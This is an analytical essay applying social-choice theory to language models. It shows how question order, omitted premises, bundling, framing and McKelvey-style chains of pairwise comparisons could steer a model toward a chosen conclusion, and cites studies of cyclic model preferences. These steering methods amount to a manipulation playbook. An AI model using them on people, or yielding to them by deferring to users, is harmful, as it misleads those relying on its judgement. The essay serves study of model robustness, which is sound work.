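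There are now 24 possible orders, and the model supports the ban only in the six that put R last. Someone who wants it to support the ban must therefore get it to accept the rule and both premises before asking about the ban. If the ban comes up earlier, the model rejects it and can then accept the rule and both premises only by being inconsistent.

### Other ways of combining opinions

List shows that this problem extends beyond majority voting to the other methods covered by List and Pettit's impossibility theorem, which treat all people and all propositions alike. If a group forms its dispositions by such a method and stands by its earlier answers, it is not guaranteed to both settle every question and reach the same result in every order for every combination of complete and consistent individual opinions.

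The proof builds on that theorem. When a proposition comes first, no earlier answers constrain the group, so it follows its disposition. Any proposition could come first, so if the order makes no difference, the group must follow its disposition on every proposition. Since the outcome set is complete and consistent, the dispositions must be too, but no method of this kind can guarantee that they will be.

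The result means that under any such method the order matters for some combination of opinions, though not necessarily for every group. Dietrich and List show that, under majority voting with an odd number of voters, different orders can lead to opposite conclusions if and only if the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. This is also the exact condition under which majority answers can contradict one another.

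Language models don't give everyone equal weight, because some people write far more than others and developers choose what to include. This is unlikely to help much. Suppose the three blocs in the phone example carry 40%, 35% and 25% of the weight. P then has 75% support, Q has 65%, and the rejection of R has 60%, so the majority answers are the same as before. Unequal weights remove the problem in this example only if one bloc carries at least half of the total by itself. (List examines three escape routes, in which the group leaves some questions undecided, follows one person, or has members whose opinions happen to fit a pattern.)

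### Choosing the order and voting insincerely

List distinguishes two kinds of manipulation that path dependence makes possible. In one, an agenda setter chooses the order of the questions. In the budget example, someone who wants more money for defence would leave taxes until last, and someone who opposes it would leave defence until last.

Members can also vote insincerely. Suppose they vote on taxes, education, health care and defence, in that order, and Member 3 cares most about defence. If she votes honestly, the government commits itself to education and health care and has no room left for more defence spending. If she votes against the health care increase, even though she supports it, the increase fails and the government can then approve more money for defence without raising taxes.

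Dietrich and List prove that, under mild conditions, a method of deciding propositions in sequence is safe from insincere voting if and only if the order doesn't affect the outcome. A committee can stop its chair from exploiting the order by fixing it in the rules, but members can still vote insincerely on early questions to influence later ones.

When the "group" is a trained language model, choosing the order of the questions is the only way left to steer the conclusion. The people whose writing the model learned from aren't part of the conversation, so they can't change what they wrote in response to where the questions are leading. Someone could publish insincere text in the hope that developers will train on it, but they would have to do so before knowing what users will ask or in what order.

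Insincere voting could return in a system where several AI agents vote on a joint answer. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one case where these problems arise, and note that many methods of combining judgements are open to strategic voting.

### From the committee to the chat

List points out that an agenda setter needs enough information and computing power to find the right order. A committee chair often lacks the information. To learn the members' dispositions, the chair would have to ask them about each proposition separately. The members might not answer honestly, they would remember what they had said, and they might guess what the chair was planning. A formal vote would reveal the majority's view, but it would also bind the committee to it.

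A chatbot user has none of these difficulties. The user can ask the model about each proposition in a new conversation. The answer to one question then does not affect the next, unless the product carries memories between chats. Four short conversations are enough to find a model's dispositions on P, Q, R and the connecting rule. The user can then work out the order of the questions and use it in a fifth conversation.

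If the model's answers vary, the user can ask each question several times in separate conversations and take the more frequent answer. If the model says yes two thirds of the time, asking 25 times will produce a majority for "yes" about 96% of the time. This is tedious by hand but easy for a program. The user can also abandon an attempt that goes wrong, start again, and show other people only the conversation that worked, whereas a committee's earlier votes stay in the minutes.

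A committee can guard against steering by fixing the order of business before anyone knows how the votes will go. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) adopts majority voting in a fixed order as a way to reach consistent group judgements without a dictator. In a chat, the person who wants the answer normally decides what to ask next, so the order is not fixed in advance.

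A user can steer the model without intending to. A teacher who wants to understand the phone debate might ask first about the evidence on learning, then about the school's powers, and finally about a ban. A parent who has just heard about the proposal might ask about the ban straight away. If the model follows the priority-to-the-past rule, the teacher will get the answer that the school should ban phones, and the parent will get the opposite answer. Both conversations will be coherent, and neither user will have any reason to suspect that the order mattered.

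### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers only propositions on which a model's dispositions conflict, so a contradiction somewhere in those dispositions does not let users lead the model to whichever conclusion they like. Suppose most people also think that pupils should wear uniforms, and nothing else on the agenda bears on this. The model will then accept uniforms whatever the order of the questions. To reverse that answer, a user would need other propositions that the model accepts and that together imply that pupils should not wear uniforms.

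List's theory also has no degrees of belief. A disposition backed by 51% of opinion counts as much as one backed by 99%, which is how a government can end up with a tax rise that all its members oppose. Real models may be easier to move on questions where their answer was nearly a toss-up. List mentions that one could extend the theory to degrees of belief, but his theorems don't cover them.

The priority-to-the-past rule requires the agent to notice everything that its earlier answers imply. This is not hard with P, Q and the connecting rule, and the user can spell out the inference if the model misses it, but it gets harder as the conversation grows. A model also has more freedom in an ordinary chat than on a yes-or-no agenda. It might say that phones do some harm, that a school may sometimes overrule parents, and that a complete ban would still go too far. These answers are consistent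 because the model has never accepted P, Q and the rule in the strict form that would commit it to R.

Above all, the theorem assumes that the model stays consistent with its earlier answers. List gives several reasons why a committee might do this, including respect for precedent, the need to stay credible with voters, and the difficulty of reversing a decision. None of these clearly applies to a chatbot, which can easily take back an answer. Experiments are needed to test whether an answer already in the conversation changes later ones.

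Standing by earlier answers keeps a model consistent within a conversation, but it also lets the user control the conclusion through the order of the questions. A model that ignored its earlier answers would say yes to P, yes to Q and no to R in every order, so no order could steer it, but it would openly contradict itself. If it stood by its earlier answers half the time, a user who asked about P and Q first would get it to support the ban half the time.

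A model could instead follow what List calls a *priority-to-the-present* rule, under which the newest answer prevails and the agent revises earlier ones to fit. Earlier questions could then not change the model's answer to the current one. If a user asked about P, Q and then R, the model would still reject the ban, and would have to retract its answer about either the harm or the school's powers.

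The order would still affect the model's final position. List does not specify which earlier answer the agent should give up, but suppose it always gives up the oldest one that contributes to the conflict. If the user asks about R, then P, then Q, the model rejects the ban, accepts that phones do harm, and accepts that the school may act. To keep the two newer answers, it must withdraw its rejection of the ban and support it. Under this rule, the model would end up supporting the ban in two of the six orders, the ones that put R first. A user who wanted that result would ask about the ban first instead of last.

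## How the choice and framing of questions can decide the conclusion

Suppose a community must decide whether to repair its roads. Everyone agrees that the repairs should go ahead if and only if the roads are important, the weather is right and there is money for the work. A fifth of the community thinks the roads are unimportant, another fifth thinks the weather is wrong, and another fifth thinks there is no money. Each of these groups thinks the other two conditions are met, and the remaining two fifths think all three are.

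If the council asks about each condition separately, 80% say yes each time, so the repairs go ahead. If it asks whether all three conditions hold, only 40% say yes, so the roads aren't repaired. The council could also ask about importance and weather together, which gets 60%, and then about money, which gets 80%. The majority disappears only when all three conditions are in the same question.

This happens because different people object to each condition. If the same fifth of the community rejected all three conditions, 80% would accept each one and 80% would accept them all. In general, if there are k conditions and a separate group, making up a share r of the community, rejects each one, then each condition has support 1 − r but the whole set has support 1 − kr. With ten conditions and groups of 6%, each condition has 94% support, but only 40% of the community accepts all ten.

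### Leaving a question out

The result in this example depends on which questions the council asks, not on their order. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) analyses this kind of influence in general terms.

In Dietrich's example, the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. He knows that most members think prices won't rise, so he takes that question off the agenda. He asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise. One member accepts both claims, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Both claims pass by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

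The same trick works on all three propositions in the phone example, if everyone accepts that the school should ban phones (R) exactly when phones harm learning (P) and the school may restrict what harms learning (Q):

| Questions asked | Majority answers | What they imply | Majority answer to the omitted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Yes, yes | R: yes | R: no |
| P and R | Yes, no | Q: no | Q: yes |
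| Q and R | Yes, no | P: no | P: yes |

A user who wants to reverse one of these answers can leave that question out and infer the answer from the other two.

Dietrich treats a change of order as a different kind of manipulation, because it changes how the group decides but not the propositions themselves. It works only on a group that stands by its earlier answers, and at some point it forces the group to go against its own disposition. The bank's board, by contrast, always votes as most of its members think, and the chair avoids the one question that would have revealed the conflict.

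If a language model ignored its earlier answers, a user therefore couldn't steer it by reordering the questions, but could still mislead people by leaving one out. The user could ask about P and Q in two separate conversations and then tell others that the model's views support a ban, even though the model never gave that answer and would have given the opposite one if asked.

Adding questions can also change an answer if the group tries to keep its answers consistent. Suppose a school board first settles any premises on its agenda, then derives its other answers from them. The board rejects the ban if it is the only item on the agenda, but supports it if someone adds P and Q. This can't happen under proposition-wise majority.

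### Bundling unrelated questions

A questioner can also combine logically unrelated matters into one question. Suppose a school proposes uniforms, an earlier start and Saturday lessons to a public made up of five equal groups. Three groups each like a different pair of the proposals, and the other two dislike all three. Each proposal has only 40% support, but if people accept a package when they like most of it, 60% accept all three together.

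*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) studies a chair who groups independent issues into packages and has the judges give a single answer to each package. If the probability that the judges agree with her is below one half, she can't use bundling to force her opinion on even one issue. When agreement is more likely, a set of packages may exist that gets her opinion approved on every issue, and she can find it efficiently.

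Bundling has legitimate uses, since it saves a group time. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis find in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* that it generally benefits the group, despite the danger named in the title. Unlike Alon and colleagues' judges, a chatbot can answer each part of a bundle separately, unless the user demands a one-word answer.

### What immunity would require

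Dietrich asks when the choice of agenda makes no difference. Suppose each person i has a complete and consistent set of views, Jᵢ, on everything the agenda setter might ask about. Let G(X) be the group's answers when the agenda is X and each person answers according to Jᵢ. The *scope* of X contains every proposition whose truth or falsity follows from any complete and consistent set of answers on X. If X contains P and Q, for example, its scope also contains "P and Q" and "P or Q".

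Dietrich defines three kinds of *agenda-insensitivity*. Each must hold for any two agendas X and Y that the setter could choose, and for any combination of individual views:

- *Basic*: the group gives the same answer to any question that is on both agendas. In symbols, p ∈ G(X) ⇔ p ∈ G(Y) for every p in X ∩ Y.
- *Full*: the two agendas also agree on whatever the answers imply. In symbols, G(X) entails p ⇔ G(Y) entails p, for every p in scope(X) ∩ scope(Y).
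- *Focal*: the condition for full insensitivity holds at least for every p that all the individual sets J₁, …, Jₙ entail.

Proposition-wise majority passes the basic test, because adding or removing other questions never changes its answer to a given question. It fails the full test even on an agenda of just P and Q, where its answers never contradict each other. The majority across the three blocs accepts P and accepts Q, which together imply "P and Q", but it rejects "P and Q" if asked about it directly.

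It can also fail the focal test. In List and Pettit's workplace example, the majority answers on three premises together imply a sacrifice that every employee rejects.

Two properties of the aggregation rule F turn out to matter most. The first is *independence*, the half of List and Pettit's systematicity condition under which the group's verdict on p depends only on what people think of p. If J₁, …, Jₙ and J₁′, …, Jₙ′ are two possible combinations of individual views and p ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ p ∈ Jᵢ′ for every person i, then

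p ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ⇔ p ∈ F(J₁′, …, Jₙ′).

The second is *implicit consensus preservation*. For every p in the agenda's scope, if every Jᵢ entails p, then F(J₁, …, Jₙ) must entail p too.

Basic insensitivity requires independence and requires the rules for smaller and larger agendas to fit together. Focal insensitivity amounts to implicit consensus preservation if the group adopts any complete set of answers that all its members share.

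Implicit consensus preservation is very demanding. Each person's views entail the proposition "either everything in J₁ is true, or everything in J₂ is true, and so on up to Jₙ", so the group's answers must entail it as well. They can do so only if they match one person's answers exactly. In the phone example, the group would have to adopt the whole view of one of the three blocs.

Dietrich's impossibility theorem covers groups of at least three people and rules that always turn complete and consistent individual views into complete and consistent group answers. On almost every agenda, the only such rules that satisfy both properties are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the same person's views. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and *nested* agendas, whose propositions form a chain in which each entails the next, such as "Prices will rise by at most 1%", "by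 at most 2%" and "by at most 3%". On a nested agenda, people's views always meet List's condition of unidimensional alignment, so majority voting satisfies both properties if the number of people is odd.

The phone agenda has three questions and isn't nested, so the theorem applies. A model that always answered as the first bloc would be immune to the choice of questions, but it would no longer mirror the majority. Full insensitivity is even harder to achieve, because on any agenda with more than one question, only dictatorships and rules that give the same answers whatever people think are fully insensitive.

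A user could change the conclusion without changing the subject. Instead of asking about P and Q separately, the user could ask about the four possible combinations: both are true, only P is true, only Q is true, or neither is true. These questions cover the same ground, but a third of the public supports each of the first three and nobody supports the fourth. A model that mirrors the majority therefore rejects all four, although one of them must be true. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, argue that re-expressing the questions in this way should not affect a group's judgement. They find reasonable rules with this property, but the rules have undesirable consequences, such as no longer treating people alike. Letting the group leave some questions unanswered avoids these consequences.

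A more modest aim is to stop unrelated questions from influencing one another. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, show that several known rules achieve this, including the *median rule*, which chooses the consistent set of answers that agrees most with the individuals' answers overall. Under such a rule, adding questions about school uniforms can't change the answer on phones, though adding questions about harm or parents' rights still might.

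### Asking for reasons or for the conclusion

In both the road and phone examples, the questioner can choose between two procedures. In *premise-based* questioning, the questioner asks about the reasons and derives the conclusion from the answers. In *conclusion-based* questioning, the questioner asks for the conclusion directly. A majority-mirroring model's answers support the phone ban under the first procedure and reject it under the second.

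One argument for asking about the premises is that it produces reasons along with a decision. If the school bans phones because they harm learning and because it is entitled to act on such harm, parents can challenge either claim, and the school knows what to do about the next distraction. Simply counting a majority against the ban provides no shared reasons, since the second and third blocs oppose it on incompatible grounds.

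Premise-based questioning can also be more accurate. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of judging each of P and Q correctly, independently of other people and of their own other answer. If both premises are true, about 60% of a large public accepts each one, but only about 36% accepts both. Asking about the premises therefore leads to the correct conclusion that the ban is justified, while asking about the ban directly leads to its rejection. If either premise is false, most people reject that premise, so both methods give the correct answer, which is to reject the ban. Under these assumptions, the direct question gives the wrong answer for every justified ban unless people's accuracy on each premise exceeds about 71%.

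Sometimes nobody has an opinion about the conclusion. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes a program that should recommend *The Lord of the Rings* to anyone who is over thirteen, has watched at least two other fantasy films and hasn't expressed dislike of the books. The information may come from several websites, none of which contains an opinion on the recommendation, so the program has to start from the premises.

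The case for asking directly is that it gives people the result they support. It may also be safer when the public shares a mistaken belief. Suppose phones are harmless, but 60% of people think otherwise and 60% accept the school's right to act. Asking about each premise separately then leads to an unjustified ban. If the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% support the ban when asked directly, which avoids the mistake. The accuracy argument also may not apply to whether a school may overrule parents, since that is partly a question of values.

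Premise-based questioning also gives more power to whoever picks the premises. Suppose two thirds of the public also accept that pupils need phones to reach their parents, and two thirds accept that a school shouldn't take away what pupils need. Those premises support the opposite conclusion to the one P and Q support. A direct question about the ban leaves less room for such selection, although its wording still matters.

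People's preference between the procedures isn't stable. Bonnefon ran two experiments in which the same participants considered judgements in positive and negative frames. Changing the frame could reverse which procedure they preferred, and this produced large swings in the collective judgement they endorsed. If users or voters choose the procedure case by case, framing may therefore still decide the conclusion.

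### How one question can act like several

A *framing effect* occurs when the presentation of a decision changes what someone chooses although the options stay the same. Gold and List explain this as a hidden series of questions. Before deciding on the *target* proposition, a person considers various *background* propositions, and the presentation affects which of them come to mind first. On their account, a framing effect occurs when two conditions hold:

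- The *empirical condition*: different presentations lead the person to consider the propositions in different orders, Ω₁ and Ω₂.
- The *logical condition*: these orders lead to different decisions on the target φ. In the clearest case, the outcome set M(δ, Ω₁) contains φ and M(δ, Ω₂) contains not-φ.

Opposite decisions are possible only if the person's initial dispositions conflict over φ, as List's theorem on path dependence requires.

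The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The programmes are the same in both versions, but 72% of participants chose the first programme in the first version and only 22% did in the second.

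Gold and List's theory can explain this if people find two principles plausible. One is that it is wrong to risk saving nobody when some people could be saved for certain. The other is that it is wrong to accept certain deaths when there is a chance that nobody will die. The word "saved" brings the first principle to mind, and the word "die" brings the second. Whichever principle people think of first settles their choice before they consider the other.

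If language models work in a similar way, one leading question could replace a whole series. A user might ask, "Since phones harm learning, and a school may restrict what harms learning, should it ban them?" This puts both premises before the target, so a majority-mirroring model that follows the priority-to-the-past rule should say yes. If the user instead asks, "Schools may restrict whatever harms learning, but they shouldn't ban phones. Do phones harm learning?", the same model should say no. In both cases, the model answers without ever having explicitly agreed to the premises.

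The theory also predicts when a leading question will fail. If the question rests on a claim that the model rejects when asked about it alone, mentioning the claim shouldn't change the answer. A model that changes its answer anyway may be deferring to the user.

It is less clear what counts as a model's initial disposition. If every way of asking a question introduces some background propositions, so does asking it in a fresh conversation, and there may be no neutral wording that shows what the model would say about the target proposition by itself. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which introduces background propositions the user didn't choose, so the user's wording may have less control over how they reach a conclusion.

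### When different words ask a different question

Gold and List's account requires the target to stay the same, but often it doesn't. "Should the school ban phones?" could mean a ban during lessons or a ban on bringing them to school at all, and "Should the school confiscate phones?" asks about one way of enforcing a ban. Someone can consistently say yes to one of these and no to another. In Dietrich's terms, the agenda has changed, even if the user thinks they have only reworded the question.

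The disease example has this problem too. A participant might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On these readings, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to choose it only in the first. Stating both numbers in both versions, 200 saved and 400 dead, would remove the ambiguity but also weaken the frame.

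Dietrich's analysis assumes that people's views stay fixed whatever the agenda, so it doesn't cover the possibility that a language model's estimate of those views shifts with the wording. If a model's answer changes when only the option labels or phrasing change, the shift may be unrelated to conflicting opinions in its training text.

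## Chains of pairwise choices and McKelvey's chaos theorem

A user can also steer a language model by asking it to compare two policies, then the winner with another, and so on until the policy they want wins. If the model compares policies as a majority would, its choices may form a Condorcet cycle, and the final winner then depends on which comparisons the user chose.

Among three fixed policies, such cycles may be rare in a large public. But many policies involve amounts, such as budgets or hours, so the user can make up a new option at every step. In the 1970s the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that someone with this freedom can almost always lead a majority from any option to any other. Political scientists call this result the chaos theorem.

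### Policies as points

Suppose a school is deciding how much to change its yearly spending on music and sport. Each policy is a point (x, y), where x is the change for music and y is the change for sport, both in thousands of pounds. The public consists of three equal blocs, and each has an *ideal point*, the policy it likes best:

- A wants to leave both budgets alone: (0, 0).
- B wants £6,000 more for music and no change for sport: (6, 0).
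- C wants £3,000 more for music and £5,000 more for sport: (3, 5).

In the simplest *spatial model*, people prefer whichever policy is nearer to their ideal point. One policy *beats* another if more people prefer it, and a policy is *unbeaten* if no other policy beats it.

If the vote were only about the music budget, no other amount would beat spending £3,000 more, which is the favourite of C, the middle voter. A and C would vote against any higher figure, and B and C against any lower one.

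With two budgets, there is usually no unbeaten policy. University of Georgia's *Spatial Voting (Multiple Dimensions)*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact condition for one to exist with an odd number of voters. The policy must be one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must pair off so that each pair's ideal points lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides. A small change in one voter's views usually breaks this condition. The three blocs don't meet it, because their ideal points form a triangle.

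McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, dealt with people who prefer nearer points in a space of two or more dimensions. If no point is unbeaten, then for any two points x and y there is a finite chain

x = z₀, z₁, z₂, …, zₖ = y

in which each point beats the one before it.

Real preferences are rarely this simple. Someone might care far more about music than about sport, or want more sport only if music gets more too. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to any preferences that a continuous utility function can represent, as long as no two people's preferences coincide locally. A chain then links almost any two points, unless the options meet extremely restrictive conditions. The chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some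 available alternative.

The 1979 theorem also covers many voting rules besides simple majority. It applies to any rule under which, however the voters split into two camps, one camp has the power to decide. Weighted majority voting without ties is such a rule, so giving some writers more weight than others would not by itself exempt a model from the theorem.

### Three votes to a policy nobody wants

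Suppose the school starts with a compromise, (3, 2), which gives £3,000 more to music and £2,000 more to sport. We can find a policy that beats it by first reflecting (3, 2) across the line through A's and C's ideal points. Every point on that line is as far from the reflection as from (3, 2), so A and C like the two policies equally. A policy slightly closer to the line, directly between it and the reflection, is nearer to both ideal points than (3, 2) is, so it wins both votes.

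The reflection of a point p across a line through a, with a direction u of length 1, is

p* = 2(a + [(p − a) · u]u) − p.

For the line through A and C, a is (0, 0) and u is (3, 5)/√34, which puts the reflection of (3, 2) at about (0.35, 3.59). The policy (0.4, 3.55) is slightly closer to the line, so A and C vote for it. The setter then does the same with the line through B and C, and finally with the line through A and B:

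| Policy now in force | Who voted for it | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | Starting point | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| (0.4, 3.55) | A and C | 3.57 | 6.63 | 2.98 |
| (5.45, 6.55) | B and C | 8.52 | 6.57 | 2.90 |
| (5.45, −6.5) | A and B | 8.48 | 6.52 | 11.76 |

The school ends up cutting £6,500 from sport, although no bloc wants to cut sport. All three blocs are much worse off than at the start, even though two of the three supported each change. In every vote the two winning blocs get less than 0.1 closer to their ideal points, while the losing bloc ends up 3.0, 4.9 and then 8.9 farther away. The result of a majority vote depends only on how many people prefer a change, so the size of these losses doesn't affect it.

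All three blocs would now vote to return to (3, 2), so the four policies form a cycle.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use *median lines* to explain why someone can always build such a chain. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that meets every median line. With three voters, it is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points. In the school example, its centre is at about (3, 1.7) and its radius, r, is about 1.7. With an odd number of voters, an unbeaten policy exists only if all the median lines cross at a single point, which makes r zero.

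If r is greater than zero, at least three median lines just touch the edge of the yolk. For any policy, at least one of these lines has the policy and the centre of the yolk on the same side. Reflecting the policy across that line takes it farther from the centre. If the policy is at distance d from the centre and h from the line, its reflection is at distance

√(d² + 4hr).

The setter can always choose a line for which h is at least r, so the chain can move outwards as far as the setter likes. Feld and colleagues also show that a policy beats any other that is more than 2r farther from the centre. So to reach a target, the setter can lead the chain to a policy more than 2r farther from the centre than the target, and then propose the target.

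### Asking which policy is better

In a chat, each vote becomes a question such as "Which of these two policies is better?" The user then pairs the winner with a new rival in the next question. The order-of-questions method from List's theorem works only if the model stays consistent with its earlier answers. A chain of comparisons works just as well when the model doesn't remember them, because the user keeps track of the winner and can ask each question in a new conversation.

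If the user asked a model that mirrors the three blocs to compare the first policy, (3, 2), with the last, (5.45, −6.5), it would choose the first. The user still ends up with an accurate but misleading record in which the model judged every change to be an improvement. The chain could do more harm in a program that uses a model to revise a plan and keeps each draft the model rates above the current one, because the program would carry out every step.

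For this method to work, three things must hold:

- The model chooses between two policies by majority comparison.
- None of the policies the user could propose is majority-unbeaten.
- The user can find a policy that beats the current winner.

A chatbot user can meet the last condition by trying one rival after another in separate conversations until one wins.

But the winning blocs gain very little at each step, so the chain breaks easily. Suppose people who barely prefer one policy to another choose at random. In the first vote of the school example, A and C would each support the change half the time and B would always oppose it, so the change would get only a third of the vote on average. A model that had learned from such people would reject it. The user could offer A and C a bigger gain by choosing a policy nearer the line between them, but the chain would then move outwards more slowly.

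The name "chaos theorem" is also misleading. According to the University of Georgia slides, it is a common mistake to think that McKelvey's theorem implies chaos. The theorem shows how far an agenda setter could lead a majority, but it doesn't show that majority choices drift when there is no setter.

The same slides present a theorem by Dougherty and Edward that limits the damage a setter can do. If one of the voters makes the last proposal and chooses it to suit themselves, the group ends up with a policy that no alternative would improve for everyone. That voter has no reason to propose something that is bad for everyone, including themselves. The theorem doesn't cover a chatbot user, who isn't one of the people whose opinions the model learned from. A user who wants to cut the sport budget may be happy with a policy that all three blocs dislike.

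### What keeps the chain near the centre

Before McKelvey published his theorem, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that majority cycles would matter little in practice, because he expected that with many voters they would occur only among policies in a small area near the middle of opinion. McKelvey's theorem shows that this isn't strictly true, because if there are cycles at all, they spread through the whole policy space. Feld and colleagues' work on the yolk still supports much of Tullock's practical point.

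A single vote can move the policy at most 2r farther from the centre of the yolk. From a starting distance of d, a chain of k votes can therefore reach at most

d + 2kr.

In the school example, the distance from the centre is 0.3 for the starting point and 8.6 for the final policy. Since 2r is about 3.4, no chain could get from one to the other in fewer than three votes. If the yolk had a radius of only 0.1, the chain would need at least 42 votes. From any starting point, though, the setter can reach any policy closer to the centre in at most two votes.

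Feld and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that the yolk is small compared with the spread of opinion in most electorates and that, if anything, it shrinks as more people join. Adding people may not be enough to shrink it, because that depends on some of them holding views in between those of A, B and C. If a million people held views very close to A's, a million close to B's and a million close to C's, the yolk would be almost as large as it is with three voters.

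This limit also applies to a majority-mirroring model, because it depends on people's opinions and not on how they behave when they vote. A model that has learned from millions of writers with widely spread views should be hard to lead far from the centre. It should be easier to lead on questions where opinion has split into a few separate camps. The number of steps matters less than it does for a committee, because a parliament would not hold 42 votes on the same budget, but a program can put hundreds of questions to a model.

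*Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Feld and Grofman, 1990) applies the same geometry to a single person's preferences. Feld and Grofman imagine a person with several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, who chooses whichever option is closer to most of these points. Such a person can have cyclic preferences, but always prefers one option to another if it is more than 2r closer to the centre. Three options at the corners of an equilateral triangle can form a cycle only if the middle of the triangle is less than 2r from that centre. Feld and Grofman compare this with tennis rankings, where one might see cycles among players of similar strength but wouldn't expect one among the players ranked 1st, 50th and 100th.

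A majority-mirroring model is close to what they describe. If it has a small yolk, it should choose consistently between very good and very bad policies and be unreliable mainly when choosing between policies of similar merit.

Committees also have rules that restrict the setter. One possible rule requires each new proposal to be close to the current policy. In an example from Feld and colleagues, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 away from the current policy. At a distance of 10 from the centre, each vote can then move the policy outwards by at most 0.58, compared with nearly 2 without the rule. At a distance of 30, the limit is 0.2. The rule slows outward movement because long outward chains have to swing from one side of the space to the other, as the school's sport budget does when it goes from up £6,550 to down £6,500. In a chat, the user is free to propose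 such swings.

Parliaments in the English-speaking world often hold the vote on the existing policy last, so the proposal that wins the earlier votes still has to beat that policy directly. The sport cut would lose this final vote unanimously, but a user questioning a model doesn't have to include that comparison.

Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time. Suppose the school settles the music budget first, where the middle position is £3,000 more, and then the sport budget, where the middle position is no change. The result is (3, 0), and no series of amendments that each change only one budget can replace it.

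This gives a unique result only once someone has chosen the dimensions. Suppose the school instead votes on the total increase, x + y, and then on how much more music should get than sport, x − y. The three blocs want totals of 0, 6 and 8, and differences of 0, 6 and −2. The middle values are 6 and 0, which gives (3, 3), so the sport budget now rises by £3,000. Shepsle's procedure would prevent long chains with a chatbot, but only if the user accepted it. A user who chose the dimensions would still influence the result.

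McKelvey's chain also relies on people voting for whichever policy they prefer at each step, without thinking ahead. They can do little else when the setter reveals the options one at a time, but if they know the whole agenda, they can vote strategically. In the second vote of the school example, C supports (5.45, 6.55) over (0.4, 3.55). If C knows that the sport cut comes next and will win, it does better to vote for (0.4, 3.55). A already prefers that policy, so it wins and the chain stops.

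Shepsle and Weingast turned this into a general limit using the idea of covering. A policy x *covers* y if x beats y, beats everything that y beats, and beats or ties everything that y ties. The *uncovered set* contains the policies that no other policy covers. When people know the agenda in advance and vote strategically, the setter can't reach any policy that the starting point covers. As Feld and colleagues explain, a policy covers any other policy that is more than 4r farther from the centre, so the result can be at most d + 4r from the centre, however long the agenda. In the school example this limit is about 7.1, so the setter can't reach the sport cut, which is 8.6 from the centre.

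This protection doesn't apply in an ordinary chat. A model that answers each question in a fresh conversation has no information about the next one. It could plan ahead only if it had information about whether the user would replace the winner, and with what.

### Whether models' choices form cycles

None of this works on a model with one stable ranking of the options. If the model always chooses the higher-ranked option, each winner ranks above the one before, so the chain can never return to its starting point or reach any option ranked below it. The user can still choose which higher-ranked options to offer the model.

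The ranking has to be reliable as well as consistent. Suppose a model accepts a slightly worse option 45% of the time. A user who retries each small step until it succeeds needs an average of about 2.2 attempts per step, and can gradually lead the model down its own ranking. This method exploits random variation, so it requires neither a cycle nor conflicting opinions.

Noise can also look like a cycle. A model that answered each of three comparisons by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that claiming a person's preferences violate transitivity requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that such evidence is lacking. The same caution seems sensible with language models, and recent studies have tried to separate cycles from noise in several ways.

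In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each question described two moral violations, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse, and asked which was worse. The violations represented seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, which gives 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six sets of violations with different levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, giving 12 sets of answers for each model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random variation between attempts could not affect the results.

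They then checked whether each set of answers fitted three possible patterns:

| Pattern | Sets of answers that fitted |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with the higher-ranked option chosen at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with the higher-ranked option chosen at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A random draw from several consistent rankings | 13 of 60 |

In 24 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers contained a cycle. That is a lot for someone who hopes to rely on the model's judgement, but far fewer than random answers would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible ways to answer 21 comparisons among seven options fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2's answers fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, six of them at the 90% level. DeepSeek's did so in nine sets, but never at the 90% level, so its ranking was usually consistent but weak.

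Where there was a ranking, the top and bottom varied less than the middle. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and disrespect for authority and disloyalty were the last two in 20. Feld and Grofman's geometry predicts roughly this pattern, although many other explanations would fit too.

In 26 of the 30 pairs of sets that differed only in the order of the two options, the model's ranking or its cycles changed. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm first with one order and second to last with the other. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had also found poor transitivity and a strong bias towards one position in earlier models. Some of these cycles may therefore come from the format of the question rather than from conflicting opinions.

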